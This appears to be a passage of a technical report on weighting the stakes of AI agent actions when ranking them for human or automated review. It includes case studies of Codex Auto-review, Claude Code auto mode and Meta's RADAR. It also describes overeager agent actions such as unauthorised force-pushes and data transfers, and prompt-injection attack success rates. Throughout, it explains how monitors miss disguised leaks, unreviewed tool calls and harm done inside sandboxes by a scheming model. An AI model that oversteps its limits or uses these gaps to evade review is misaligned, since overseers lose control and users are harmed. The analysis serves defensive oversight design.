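No single unit works well for every kind of harm. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, argue that no exchange rate between an exposed customer record, a dollar and a regulatory breach is defensible. They think setting one only hides a value judgement in a constant, so they keep the harms separate and set a limit for each.

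Separate limits for each kind of harm make sense when deciding whether to deploy an agent. But a reviewer with time for one more case may have to choose between a possible leak and a possible outage, and any consistent way of choosing amounts to an exchange rate between the two harms. Giving each kind of harm its own reviewers doesn't avoid the problem, since someone has to decide how many reviewers each gets. It seems better to write the rate down, with the reasons for it, so that others can object.

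### Asking for trade-offs

People who cannot put a price on a loss may still be able to compare it with another loss. An interviewer can ask the person responsible, "How many routine harms would you accept to prevent one leak of the model's weights?" If the answer is 1,000, a leak gets 1,000 times the weight of a routine harm.

Ratios that large are hard to judge in one step, so the interviewer can break them up. If the respondent would accept 30 routine harms to prevent one sensitive harm, and 33 sensitive harms to prevent one critical harm, the ratio between critical and routine is about 1,000. As a check, the interviewer should then ask directly how many routine harms the respondent would accept to prevent one critical harm. A respondent who now answers 50 does not have a settled view, and the operator should try the ranking with both 50 and 1,000.

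A second approach is to ask respondents how high the probability of harm would have to be before they wanted someone to check an action. The review threshold derived earlier is kc/(dL), so if reviews cost the same and work equally well in each class, the thresholds are inversely proportional to the stakes. Someone who would check a routine action at one chance in ten and a critical action at one chance in 10,000 is treating the stakes of the critical action as 1,000 times higher. Security staff often make such decisions and may find this question more natural, although few people have reliable intuitions about one chance in 10,000.

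The wording also matters because people may care about severity for its own sake. Sutherland and colleagues asked participants whether a city should spend money on making a flood less likely or less damaging. Participants tended to prefer making it less damaging, and redesigning the matrix did not change this. This preference may be reasonable, since a city may be able to absorb many small floods but not one large one. But the interviewer should ask people to compare harms that are certain or equally likely, so that their views about likelihood don't affect their answers about severity.

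Whom to ask for the weights depends partly on who has the authority to set them. In *Recursive Governance* (2026), Narayanan and Nagaraj propose that the owner of each business line assign a score for potential harm and that the chief risk officer countersign it. The second signature is useful because owners have a reason to rate their own systems as vital. Nagaraj and Lee would let the treasury, security and compliance departments each set limits on their own kind of harm, but only an enterprise-wide committee could trade one kind against another. The same division would suit a review queue, because the head of security has no authority to decide how many compliance breaches a data leak is worth.

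The method is weakest for losses that nobody has experienced. A manager who has handled dozens of outages can compare two of them from memory, but can only guess about a leak of model weights, which has few precedents. That guess may reflect whatever the manager last read about such leaks. Asking several people separately will at least show how widely they disagree.

### Fitting weights to past incidents

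An organisation with a good incident log can estimate weights from recorded costs. The simplest version takes the average cost of harmful actions in each class. A more ambitious version relates cost to the four grades described earlier:

log L = b₀ + b₁(privilege) + b₂(irreversibility) + b₃(sensitivity) + b₄(reach)

Because the equation uses the logarithm of the loss, the effects of the grades multiply. If b₂ is 1.6, each extra grade of irreversibility multiplies the loss by about five. Fitting the equation replaces an arbitrary numbering of the grades with one based on losses in past incidents, though it assumes that every step up in a grade multiplies the loss by the same factor. Many organisations will also have too few incidents to estimate the equation's five numbers.

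Averages from a short log are often far too low, because a few disasters may account for most of the harm. Suppose that 199 in 200 harmful critical actions cause 5 units of harm each and the other causes 199,000. The true average is about 1,000. But a log of 20 such incidents has a 90% chance of containing no disaster, in which case the operator would set the weight at 5.

The log has no cost to average for a loss that has never happened. Leaving that class of loss out of the model has the same effect as setting its cost to zero, which would be absurd. Operators can use near misses instead. When a control blocks an attempt to delete a production database, the operator can estimate what the deletion would have cost and record it as though it had happened. Operators can also fit the model to the classes that have data, then ask people to estimate the ratio between the cost of the costliest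 of these and the cost of the class with no data. Reports of other organisations' incidents can help too, although companies tend to publish the unusual ones.

Weights based on old data can also reflect past decisions. Krisper describes a system that Austria's unemployment office introduced in 2018 to score people's chances of finding work. Its designers took the weights from historical statistics, so it gave women lower scores than men. An incident log may have a similar bias if investigators have always examined production systems more closely than internal documents. Harm to documents would then appear small mainly because nobody had added it up.

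Even a good record of accidents may also be a poor guide to attacks. Nagaraj and Lee make this point about how often agents do harm, since attackers look for methods that past data do not cover. The same applies to how much harm they do. An agent that deletes files by mistake deletes whatever happens to be there, but an attacker would choose the files whose loss does the most harm.

### Splitting severity into magnitude, reach and recovery

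A loss that nobody has seen may still have parts that somebody can estimate. Nagaraj and Lee adapt a formula that banks use for loans, in which expected loss is the probability of default, times the share of the debt the bank fails to recover, times the amount owed. Their version for agents multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its blast radius. Severity is the magnitude of the harm times the share that nobody recovers. In terms of stakes, this gives

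L = magnitude × reach × (1 − r)

where *r* is the recoverable share. For a leak of customer records, the magnitude is the cost per record and the reach is the number of records. The security team can look up the number of records, the legal department can estimate the cost of each, and the engineers can judge how much they could recover.

Nagaraj and Lee define recoverability as the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. When an operator uses this formula in the priority rule, *r* should include only recovery that would happen without the review, such as a customer noticing a deletion and support staff restoring a backup. The rule already has a factor, *d*, for the chance that a review prevents the loss, so including the reviewer's detections in *r* would count the reviewer's help twice.

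Multiplying separate estimates can mislead because the factors can worsen together. An attacker who plants instructions in text that an agent reads may also suppress the logs that would reveal the damage, and may seek extra permissions that let the damage spread further. Recovery is then hardest when the harm is greatest. Banks call this wrong-way risk, as when a borrower's debt grows just as the borrower becomes less able to pay.

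Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions of a customer-service agent, with attacks in 3% of them. An attack raised the unrecoverable share from 15% to 75% and multiplied the reach by 2.5, so a harmful action of a given magnitude caused 12.5 times the loss. Attacks also made harmful actions much more likely. Multiplying the average probability, severity and reach gave an expected loss of $838 a session, but the true figure was $1,775. Of the worst 1% of sessions, 98% involved an attack. The inputs were illustrative, so the size of the gap means little for any real agent, but multiplying averages should underestimate the loss wherever attacks worsen several factors at once.

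An operator should work out the whole loss for each situation before taking the average. Suppose an accident deletes 100,000 records worth $10 each and the team recovers 85% of them, for a loss of $150,000. An attack deletes 250,000 records and the team recovers only 25%, for a loss of $1,875,000. If a quarter of harmful deletions are attacks, the expected loss is about $581,000. Averaging the number of records deleted and the recovery rate first, and then multiplying, would give only $412,500.

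The two losses are also useful separately. If an agent has just read an email from a stranger, a harmful deletion is more likely to be part of an attack, so the weight should move towards the higher of the two losses. The operator should also test the recovery plan against an attacker. Backups that the agent's own credentials can delete may recover 85% of the loss after a mistake but nothing after an attack.

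### Weights in use

Published weights span a much narrower range than these methods would suggest. Most come from software that collects security alerts about an organisation's users and computers and ranks them for human analysts. Splunk, one of the main suppliers, gives its formula in Splunk's *Security* (2023), a question-and-answer session for customers:

risk score = impact × confidence / 100

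Impact and confidence each run from 0 to 100. In Splunk's example, a rule that detects a certain kind of download has an impact of 80 and a confidence of 70, so each detection scores 56 (80 × 70 / 100). The formula resembles probability times stakes, except that confidence describes how reliable the detection rule is in general. The person who writes the rule chooses both values by judgement, and Splunk's *How are risk score calculated for RBA* (RBA means risk-based alerting) calls them "somewhat arbitrary".

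The impact scale is also too narrow for losses that differ a thousandfold. Splunk's bands run from 0–24 for low impact to 80–100 for critical, and the midpoint of the top band is only about seven times that of the bottom one. An author could give a trivial threat an impact of 1 and a disaster 100, but the bands do not encourage it. One customer at the session asked whether people really start by "eyeballing it", with 100 for an ordinary risk, 150 or 200 for a worse one and 50 for a milder one.

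Customers can adjust a score for the user or system involved. Splunk supplies optional multipliers of 1.5 for an administrator, 1.5 for a critical destination and 1.25 for a high-priority user, so an event with all three gets about 2.8 times its original score. Customers can also add points, which the software applies before the multipliers. Additions distort the ranking in a different way, because they raise low scores by a larger proportion, and the events with low scores have the least evidence behind them. In one of Splunk's examples, a critical user gets 50 extra points, which raises a score of 120 to 170. The same 50 points would raise a score of 20 to 70.

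Elastic's *Entity risk scoring* documentation, from a competing supplier, assigns weights of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 to assets of low, medium, high and extreme impact. Its worked example shows how they enter the score. A user with an alert score of 36.16 and a weight of 2 ends up with 53.11, whereas simple doubling would give 72.32. The published figure is what results from doubling the odds, which are the score divided by its distance from 100:

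36.16 / 63.84 = 0.566

0.566 × 2 = 1.133

100 × 1.133 / (1 + 1.133) = 53.11

In older versions, privileged users also have a weight of 2. Newer versions use watchlists instead. The customer sets their weights, and the software applies them through what Elastic calls a "Bayesian update model". If the older weight for privileged users also multiplies the odds, the score of a privileged user with an extreme-impact rating would rise from 36.16 to 69.4.

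Multiplying the odds of harm by a weight keeps every score below 100, but it treats the stakes as if they were evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds to account for evidence that changes how likely harm is. An account's importance affects how much harm losing it would do, which is separate from whether someone has broken into it. Weighting the odds can therefore put actions in the wrong order when probabilities are high. Suppose one action has a 90% chance of harm and a weight of 0.5, and another has a 50% chance and a weight of 2. Their expected losses (probability times weight) are 0.45 and 1.0, so the second should come first, but their weighted odds are 4.5 and 2, which puts the first ahead. When probabilities are low, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so both methods give the same order.

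Whichever method the operator uses, weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 lead the reviewers to check the same 100 actions in the 10,000-action day as the suspicion-only rule does. The largest weight is only four times the smallest, while the probabilities of harm differ by a factor of ten, so these weights fail for the same reason as the stakes of 1, 3 and 9 considered earlier. A critical action with a 0.2% probability of harm scores 0.002 × 2 = 0.004, which is less than the 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 that a routine action with a 2% probability scores.

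Weights of 1, 5 and 25 are far from the true stakes, but they span more than a factor of ten. They would avert 45.0 units of harm, compared with 27.2 for suspicion alone and 51.5 for the true stakes. Most of the benefit comes from spreading the weights widely, and much less from getting them exactly right. The example exaggerates how sudden the change is, because it has only three levels of probability. If scores were spread evenly along a scale, weights of 0.5 to 2 would move some actions near the cutoff across it.

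Small weights also work well with the scores they were designed for. If a monitor scored the three levels of suspicion 9, 5 and 1, as in the earlier calibration example, multiplying those raw scores by 0.5, 1 and 2 would avert 48.3 units. That is partly luck, because the deciding comparison is close (5 against 4.5), but it means that an operator who converts the scores into probabilities and keeps the supplier's weights could end up with a worse ranking than before.

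Narayanan and Nagaraj use a wider range of weights in a system for grading whole agents at financial firms. Each tool gets a weight of 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads from an outside service, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible ones, such as transferring money. If these weights were multiplied by the probabilities in the 10,000-action day, a critical action at 0.2% (weight 5) would tie with a routine one at 2% (weight 0.5).

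They warn against simply adding up the weights. One of their 17 hypothetical agents searches logs and documents with 60 read-only tools, whose weights total 30, the same as six tools for moving money. Their simplest formula multiplies an agent's impact by its autonomy and then adds its tool weights. The search agent then scores 32, higher than the 29 for an agent that estimates the value of collateral. They therefore cap the tool total at 20 and give it less influence than impact and autonomy, which lowers the search agent's score to 9.2 and the collateral agent's to 15.8.

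The cap does not fully solve the problem, since the search agent's capped tool total of 20 is still higher than the 13 of an agent that executes trades. The search agent ranks lower only because its impact and autonomy are so low. The underlying problem is arguably that the range of weights is too narrow. If a tool that reads internal data had a weight of 0.005, a thousandth of the weight for an irreversible change, 60 such tools would add up to 0.3 and no cap would be necessary. To review a single action, the operator can skip the sum and use the weight of the tool that the action uses.

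Adding scores over time also causes problems. 7thdrxn, a Splunk employee, writes in *Operationalizing Entity Risk Scoring in Splunk Enterprise Security 8.3+* that a user's growing total may mean that a detection rule needs adjusting, not that the user needs investigating. Expected losses can be added correctly if they are based on calibrated probabilities and don't count the same event twice. Raw scores don't guarantee either condition, so an agent that triggers a harmless alarm all day could outrank one that has read a production password once.

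### How much a wrong weight costs

An operator will never know the true stakes exactly, and should test how much an error would matter by changing one weight, ranking the actions again, and comparing the losses that reviews would avert under each ranking. This table does so for critical actions in the 10,000-action day, with 100 reviews. Each row is a possible true loss, and the last three columns show what the reviews would avert if the operator had assumed a loss of 100, 1,000 or 10,000.

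| True loss | Suspicion alone | Assumed 100 | Assumed 1,000 | Assumed 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 14.1 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 27.2 | 48.3 | 51.5 | 47.0 |
| 10,000 | 207.2 | 390.3 | 466.4 | 470.0 |

If the true loss is 100 and the operator assumes 1,000, the ranking averts 10.0 units, barely more than ranking by suspicion alone. A tenfold error in the base rate of critical actions had the same effect earlier, because the rule depends only on the product of probability and stakes. If the true loss were below about 69, the operator would do better to ignore stakes.

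Underestimating the weight does much less harm here than overestimating it. An operator who assumes 100 when the true weight is 1,000 still averts 48.3 of a possible 51.5 units. A weight of 100 already selects the ten most suspicious critical actions, which account for most of the avoidable loss. Raising it to 1,000 only replaces 81 sensitive actions with the 81 least suspicious critical ones. With a different mix of actions, underestimating could be the worse mistake, so operators should run the test on their own logs.

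The table also suggests that rough estimates are good enough. For assumed losses above 10, the 100 selected actions change only when the loss crosses 600 or 6,000. Experts would therefore need to settle whether the loss is 500 or 700, but not whether it is 1,000 or 5,000. Finding these switching points first would avoid much unnecessary argument.

When the experts can't agree on a range, the operator should use the average of the possible losses, weighted by plausibility, rather than the most likely loss. If 100, 1,000 and 10,000 were equally plausible, the average would be 3,700. That falls in the middle range, and the ranking for that range has the highest average in the table. This method assumes that the operator wants to avert the most loss on average. An operator who is more worried about averting only a small share of the loss that could be averted might prefer the ranking for 100,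 which achieves at least 83% of the maximum in every row.

### Losses with no agreed ceiling

Averaging estimates of harm doesn't work when people can't agree on an upper limit for the harm. Some would put the harm from leaked model weights at the cost of training a replacement, while others would include anything people might do with a dangerous model for as long as copies exist. If a possible trillion-dollar loss counts for even a small share of the estimates, it determines the average.

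The switching points make this problem less serious. In the 10,000-action day, reviewers check every critical action once its assumed loss exceeds 6,000, so raising it further has no effect. People can therefore disagree about whether the loss is 10,000 or ten billion and still choose the same reviews, as long as they agree that it is above 6,000.

They can settle that by comparing what they would gain and lose. Moving from the middle range to the top one replaces nine reviews of sensitive actions with nine reviews of critical actions that look innocent. The sensitive reviews would find a harmful action about once every six days, and the critical ones about once every three years. A manager may be able to choose between these without putting a number on the loss. A manager who prefers the critical reviews is treating one critical harm as at least as bad as 6,000 routine ones.

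A very large weight on critical actions is dangerous when there are many of them. If there were 200 critical actions a day and only 100 reviews, every review would go to critical actions, and an agent could take any other action without review. The operator can prevent this by capping the weight. The cap should be an explicit decision about how much of the review budget critical actions may take, and the people who approve it should know that it is not an estimate of the loss. The cap doesn't change the order in which critical actions are reviewed, which still depends on suspicion.

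Some organisations treat a particular loss as worse than any number of lesser harms. Nagaraj and Lee argue that no weight can express this, however large, because something else could still outweigh any finite penalty. Review can't reliably enforce such a limit either. In their simulation, review alone left about 660 irreversible catastrophes in a million sessions. That figure depends on invented inputs, but any review that sometimes misses harmful actions will let some harm through if agents act often enough. Nagaraj and Lee recommend making an action that could cause such a loss impossible, for example by removing the permission it needs. If the agent must keep the permission, the operator can take the action out of the ranking and require a review every time.

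## Choosing between a product, tiers and fixed rules

An operator with calibrated scores and chosen weights can rank actions by probability times stakes, as in the derivation. The operator could instead give each stakes tier its own suspicion threshold, look up the response in a table of stakes against suspicion, or write fixed rules that exempt, review or refuse an action whatever its score. The comparison below applies all four methods to the 10,000-action day, with stakes of 1, 30 and 1,000.

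| Rule | Reviews | Expected loss averted | Reviews if critical actions double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by pL with a budget of 100 | 100 | 51.5 | 100 |
| Thresholds of 10%, 0.33% and 0.01% | 109 | 52.4 | 209 |
| Decision table with three cells sent to review | 19 | 43.4 | 29 |
| Mandatory review of critical actions | 100 | 47.0 | 200 |

The three cells are critical actions with a 2% or 0.2% probability of harm, and sensitive actions with a 2% probability. All four rules avert far more than the suspicion-only rule, which averts 27.2 units with 100 reviews. The four differ more in what the operator has to know and in what happens when the agents take more actions.

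### Ranking by a product

Ranking by a product needs the most information, because every action must have a calibrated probability and a numerical weight, plus estimates of review time and effectiveness if those vary. But the number of reviews always matches the budget.

That steady workload can hide a fall in the share of critical actions reviewed. If the agents took 200 critical actions instead of 100, the ranking would still select 91, so the share reviewed would fall from 91% to 46%. The reviewers would be as busy as before and might not notice. An operator who uses this form should track the share reviewed in each tier as well as the total.

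The product also hides errors in its inputs. A priority of 2 could come from a 0.2% chance of losing 1,000 units, or from a wrong weight on an ordinary file edit. Reviewers who see the probability and the stakes separately can catch some of these mistakes, and they also know what to look for.

### A threshold for each tier

With the threshold derived earlier, kc/(dL), an operator who knows the price of review, k, needs only one value of L per tier. With reviews that always work and all cost the same, the thresholds on the 10,000-action day are:

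| Reviews a day | Price k | Routine (L = 1) | Sensitive (L = 30) | Critical (L = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Never | 6.7% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.33% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.3% | 0.01% | 0.0003% |

A change in the budget scales every threshold by the same factor, so a team that hires more reviewers should lower all its thresholds in proportion. Lowering only the critical threshold would unintentionally change the weights, even though it may feel safer.

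The monitor produces scores, so the operator has to convert each threshold *t* into a score. With the logistic map described earlier, the conversion is

score threshold = (ln(t / (1 − t)) − b) / a

When *t* is small, each tenfold increase in stakes lowers the score threshold by about 2.3/*a* points. Suppose *a* is 0.67 and *b* is −9.9, which roughly fits a monitor that scores the day's three levels of suspicion 9, 5 and 1. Each tenfold increase then lowers the threshold by about 3.4 points. With 100 reviews a day, the thresholds would be about 11.5 for routine actions, 6.3 for sensitive ones and 1 for critical ones. Because scores stop at 10, no routine action would be reviewed, while almost every critical action would be.

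An operator without calibrated scores can still use this form by deciding how many reviews each tier gets. Giving 91 reviews to critical actions and nine to sensitive ones, and taking the highest scores within each tier, selects the same actions as the product ranking, so the allocation implicitly weights the tiers. The monitor only has to rank actions well within each tier, which is a much weaker requirement than giving correct probabilities.

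An operator can check whether the allocation is sensible by comparing the least valuable action reviewed in one tier with the most valuable action left unreviewed in another. Suppose a team sets its thresholds by feel at 2%, 2% and 0.2%. Its 109 reviews avert 45.2 units, compared with 52.4 for the 109 reviews in the opening table. The routine actions it reviews are worth 0.02 units each, while the critical actions it skips are worth 0.1, so it should move reviews from the routine actions to the critical ones.

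Fixed thresholds fail when volume changes because they don't adjust to the review budget. The doubling of critical actions would send 209 cases to a team with time for 100. The operator can raise k until the backlog clears, but someone has to be responsible for doing it. Ties are a problem even on a normal day, when 90 critical actions sit exactly at the 0.01% threshold. The rule sends 109 actions to review if the threshold includes them and 19 if it doesn't.

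Tiers also apply one threshold to actions with different stakes. If the critical tier covers stakes from 100 to 10,000 and the operator sets its threshold for 1,000, the threshold is ten times too strict for actions at the bottom of the tier and ten times too lax for those at the top. Grading errors at a tier boundary matter more, because a critical action graded as sensitive faces a threshold 33 times too high.

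### A decision table

A decision table needs only bands, such as low, medium and high, for stakes and for suspicion, with a response in each cell. A person can apply the table without a calculator, and an auditor or system owner can dispute one cell without reopening the rest. The cells can also specify different kinds of response, such as allowing an action, sending it to a person or refusing it, whereas a product of stakes and suspicion only ranks actions.

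Selecting whole cells gives only coarse control over the number of reviews. On the 10,000-action day, adding cells in the best order raises the number from 19 to 109, then to 190, 280 and 1,090. A team with time for 100 reviews would have to do either 19 or 109, unless it ranks the actions in the last cell added and works down the list until time runs out.

The example makes the table look better than it would in practice, because it has exactly three levels of suspicion and the bands match them. Real probabilities vary within a band. If a band runs from 0.1% to 1%, two actions in the same cell can differ tenfold in expected loss and still get the same response. The reversals that Cox found in risk matrices are possible here too, so the operator should estimate a typical pL for each cell and check that no cell sent to review has a lower value than one that isn't.

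### Fixed rules

A fixed rule needs only a reliable way to recognise the actions it covers, not a probability. It can require a review, block the action or exempt it, and each option has a different drawback.

Mandatory review uses a share of the budget equal to *Nc/B*, where *N* is the number of actions covered, *c* is the time each review takes and *B* is the total review time. Reviewing all 100 critical actions would use the entire budget of 100 reviews and leave nine suspicious sensitive actions unreviewed, just as giving critical actions a very large weight would. With a budget of 109 or more, the mandate would not displace any other reviews, since the ranking would reach every critical action anyway. Mandatory review of the 900 sensitive actions would take nine days' worth of reviews and avert only 12.7 units.

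Refusal takes none of the reviewers' time, but the agents lose legitimate work. Only about one critical action in 2,100 is harmful. Refusing every critical action would prevent an average of 0.47 units of harm per action, or about $24 at the $50 a unit used to set the weights. If nobody would otherwise review these actions, refusal pays only when losing a legitimate one costs less than about $24. This rules out refusing all work on production systems, but it could easily justify refusing to copy model weights to outside servers, which agents should hardly ever need to do.

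Exemption is the rule that takes the least work to run and is the easiest to get wrong. Exempting the 9,000 routine actions would cut the monitor's work by 90% and give up at most 4.2 of the day's 63.9 units. But an exemption applies to every action that fits its description. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had exempted every command beginning with "python". Since a Python script can delete files or send data anywhere, an exemption like that covers nearly everything the agent could do.

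### Auto-review in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox that limits where it can write and whether it can reach the network. An action that would exceed these limits needs approval. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends approval requests to a second AI agent instead of the user.

The sandbox therefore exempts many actions from review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the triggers for review, including blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders and commands that ask for wider permissions. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer refused seven. After four of those refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. The other three reached the user, who would have faced all 720 requests without Auto-review.

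The reviewer uses a decision table. It grades risk as low, medium, high or critical, and a separate field records the user's authorisation as unknown, low, medium or high, according to Vaughan (2026), in *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI*. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives the responses:

| Risk | Too little authorisation | Enough authorisation |
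|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | Run, if policy allows | Run, if policy allows |
| High | Refuse | Run, unless a deny rule matches |
| Critical | Refuse | Refuse |

Authorisation replaces a suspicion score here and changes the outcome only for high-risk actions. The bottom row is effectively a fixed rule. If the reviewer crashes, returns an unreadable answer or runs out of time, the action doesn't run.

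OpenAI began with something closer to a single score. *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, the code change that introduced the reviewer, had it approve only actions with a risk score below 80 out of 100. An early version of the reviewer's instructions, in *prompt changes to guardian (#14263)*, required a low or medium risk grade for any action the user had explicitly requested or had approved after being told of the danger, so a requested database deletion could get the same grade as an edit to a small file. With two fields, the deletion stays high-risk and the request is recorded separately, so an operator can later change how much authorisation such a deletion needs.

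OpenAI (2026) describes adding fixed rules for common cases. The company lets its own agents view proposed code changes and read the status and logs of its computing clusters without approval. It blocks all requests to pastebin.com, a public site for sharing text, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The rule for logs has the usual weakness of exempting "read" commands, because logs sometimes contain passwords.

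Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to cross the boundary in a sample of internal use from March 2026. Users had approved all of these requests, so the other 0.9% measures friction, though it may include a few actions that the users should have refused. The reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations.

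The reviewer also refused 99.3% of synthetic attacks in which planted instructions called for running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading files. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers the figure to 90.2%. The researchers say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough to refuse, and that they often agreed with it. If so, recall alone understates the reviewer's performance, because it gives a trivial deletion the same weight as a stolen key.

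These figures cover only actions that reach the reviewer. If a fifth of harmful actions never crossed the boundary, a reviewer with 90.3% recall would stop 72% of the total. A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs suggests that the gap can be large. The testers ran each of 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times. Attacks succeeded in 19.0% of runs when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had full access and in 5.8% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%, well short of 99.3%.

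The attacks were different, a competitor paid for the test, and OpenAI released a new version shortly afterwards. Another plausible reason for the difference is that some of the harmful calls never prompted a review. The agents browsed the web through added tools, and Auto-review checks a tool call only if the tool's labels or the user's settings require approval.

Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its aims. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox. OpenAI has since become less willing to rely on the sandbox. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) refers to a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and concludes that sandboxing should not be the only containment for highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments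 that use tools. Exempting actions from review is much safer when a monitor still reads them.

Auto-review also interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. A run of refusals is informative because ordinary refusals are rare. If each request independently had a 0.9% chance of being refused, the chance that any given three in a row would all be refused is about 1 in 1.4 million. In practice, an agent may try the same blocked task several times, so such runs will be more common than that. They should still be rare enough for a person to look at each one.

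### Auto mode in Claude Code

Auto mode, the automatic check in Claude Code, relies more on fixed rules. Anthropic exempts tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches. It also exempts edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo them through version control. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

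Users can add exemptions, but auto mode suspends any that are broad enough to allow arbitrary code. The problem OpenAI found is also common in Claude Code. In June 2026, about 48% of its active command-line users had a rule that allowed any shell command or any script in a language such as Python.

The classifier applies more than twenty block rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. It then looks for a narrow exception, such as installing a package the project already lists, and for evidence that the user authorised the action. Auto mode began with only two levels of stakes, exempt and not exempt. Deleting a scratch folder and deleting a production cluster were both in the second level, so they faced the same standard of proof.

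The error rates given earlier (0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls wrongly blocked and 17% of 52 real overeager actions missed) come from tests that Anthropic published in March 2026. Both rates depend heavily on the second stage, which released about 810 of the 850 ordinary calls that the first stage had stopped, but also released roughly five of the 52 overeager actions. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the second stage raised the share missed from 1.8% to 5.7%.

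A threshold for each tier could recover some of those losses. The second stage applies one standard to every flag, although releasing a flag on a web search risks much less than releasing one on a production deployment. Suppose 5% of the 810 released calls involved production systems or outside recipients. Having a person check those before release would add about 40 reviews per 10,000 calls. Some teams may not have time for that, but it is far fewer than 850.

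Most of the misses came from misreading the user's consent, not from overlooking the danger, so a stricter threshold might not fix them. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change). The classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

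Changing the form of the rule can help where rewording did not. The rule could require more explicit consent as the stakes rise. A vague request could authorise the agent to delete a temporary file, while a force-push would need a message that names it. Codex's table does this in part, by considering authorisation only for high-risk actions. The rule could also ignore consent for the worst actions, so that a classifier's misreading of consent can't affect the decision.

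Anthropic adopted the second option in August 2026 for transfers of code or secrets to outside destinations. Auto mode never approves these "hard denies", even at the user's request, and administrators can add rules of the same kind. A user who wants the transfer has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. The rule adds a manual step to some legitimate transfers but eliminates a class of consent errors.

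Even so, "never approves" is not a guarantee, because a model still has to recognise the transfer. The classifier in the March tests missed 57 of the 1,000 attempted leaks, many of them disguised. The later version should do better, but any leak it misidentifies will still get past the rule. A network block on a destination doesn't depend on interpretation, but it works only for destinations someone has listed. For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves.

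### RADAR at Meta

Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) decides which code changes can go into the company's codebase without the usual human review. It covers changes by people and AI agents, and examines the finished change rather than each step that produced it. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that agents accounted for more than 80% of the past year's growth in changes per developer, while the share of changes reviewed within a day was falling.

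A machine-learning model predicts how likely each change is to cause a problem, mainly a production incident. RADAR then applies a cut-off that depends on the change's source. By default, only the safest 5% of changes by human authors qualify. The cut-off is 20% for most AI sources and 50% for approved runbooks (sets of AI instructions) with a good record. Each runbook covers one well-defined job, such as removing unused code, which may be why Meta gives these runbooks a looser cut-off than it gives its own engineers.

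These cut-offs vary with the source's record, so they adjust for suspicion more than for stakes. Meta handles stakes mostly with fixed exclusions. Code that falls under US financial reporting law, open-source code and anything that already requires an extra review never qualify. A language model also reads each change. It must report confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and find only safe kinds of edit, such as added tests or corrected comments. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person, however low its predicted risk. Simple mechanical edits can skip the last two checks if someone has approved the program that makes them.

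A percentile cut-off sets the share of changes that pass, regardless of how risky they are, so it doesn't limit risk as a probability threshold does. If new agents doubled the danger of every change, a cut-off at the 50th percentile of current changes would still let half of them through. A fixed probability threshold would let fewer through and send more to reviewers. An operator who uses percentiles should therefore check regularly what probability of harm the cut-off corresponds to. Meta has some protection because it requires a runbook to have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days. It also limits how many changes each runbook can make in a day, which caps the damage a runbook can do before incidents appear in its record.

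RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and added 331,720 of them to the codebase. Engineers reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and the reviewed changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. When Meta relaxed a cut-off from the 25th to the 50th percentile, Adams and colleagues saw no sign that safety had suffered.

These ratios do not show that RADAR's review makes code safer, or even that it is as good as human review. RADAR selects changes because they look safe and excludes the most sensitive code. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the safest half of changes causes an incident, compared with 1 in 200 of the other half. The safest half will have a fiftieth of the other half's incident rate no matter who reviews them. Removing safe changes from the comparison group also makes that group look worse. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that assignment was not random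 and that their figures are not causal estimates.

RADAR's rates may also be misleadingly low because they are per change reviewed, and RADAR did not land about 200,000 of those changes. Any of these that never entered the codebase could not have caused an incident or needed reverting. If none of the 200,000 caused an incident or was reverted, the rates per landed change would be about 1.6 times as high but still low, at roughly half the revert rate of other changes and one-thirtieth of their incident rate. To learn what human review adds, Meta could send a random sample of qualifying changes to human reviewers anyway and compare the outcomes.

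The results do support the more limited conclusion that a company can let a large volume of selected changes through with few recorded incidents, which frees reviewers for other work. The study did not measure whether the reviewers then caught more problems in the risky changes.

According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, Anthropic's Claude Code team uses a classifier to sort each code change into a risk tier. Low-risk changes need no human approval, medium-risk changes need one and high-risk changes need two. A second classifier can request another human reviewer even when the tier doesn't require one, and changes to some parts of the code always need one.

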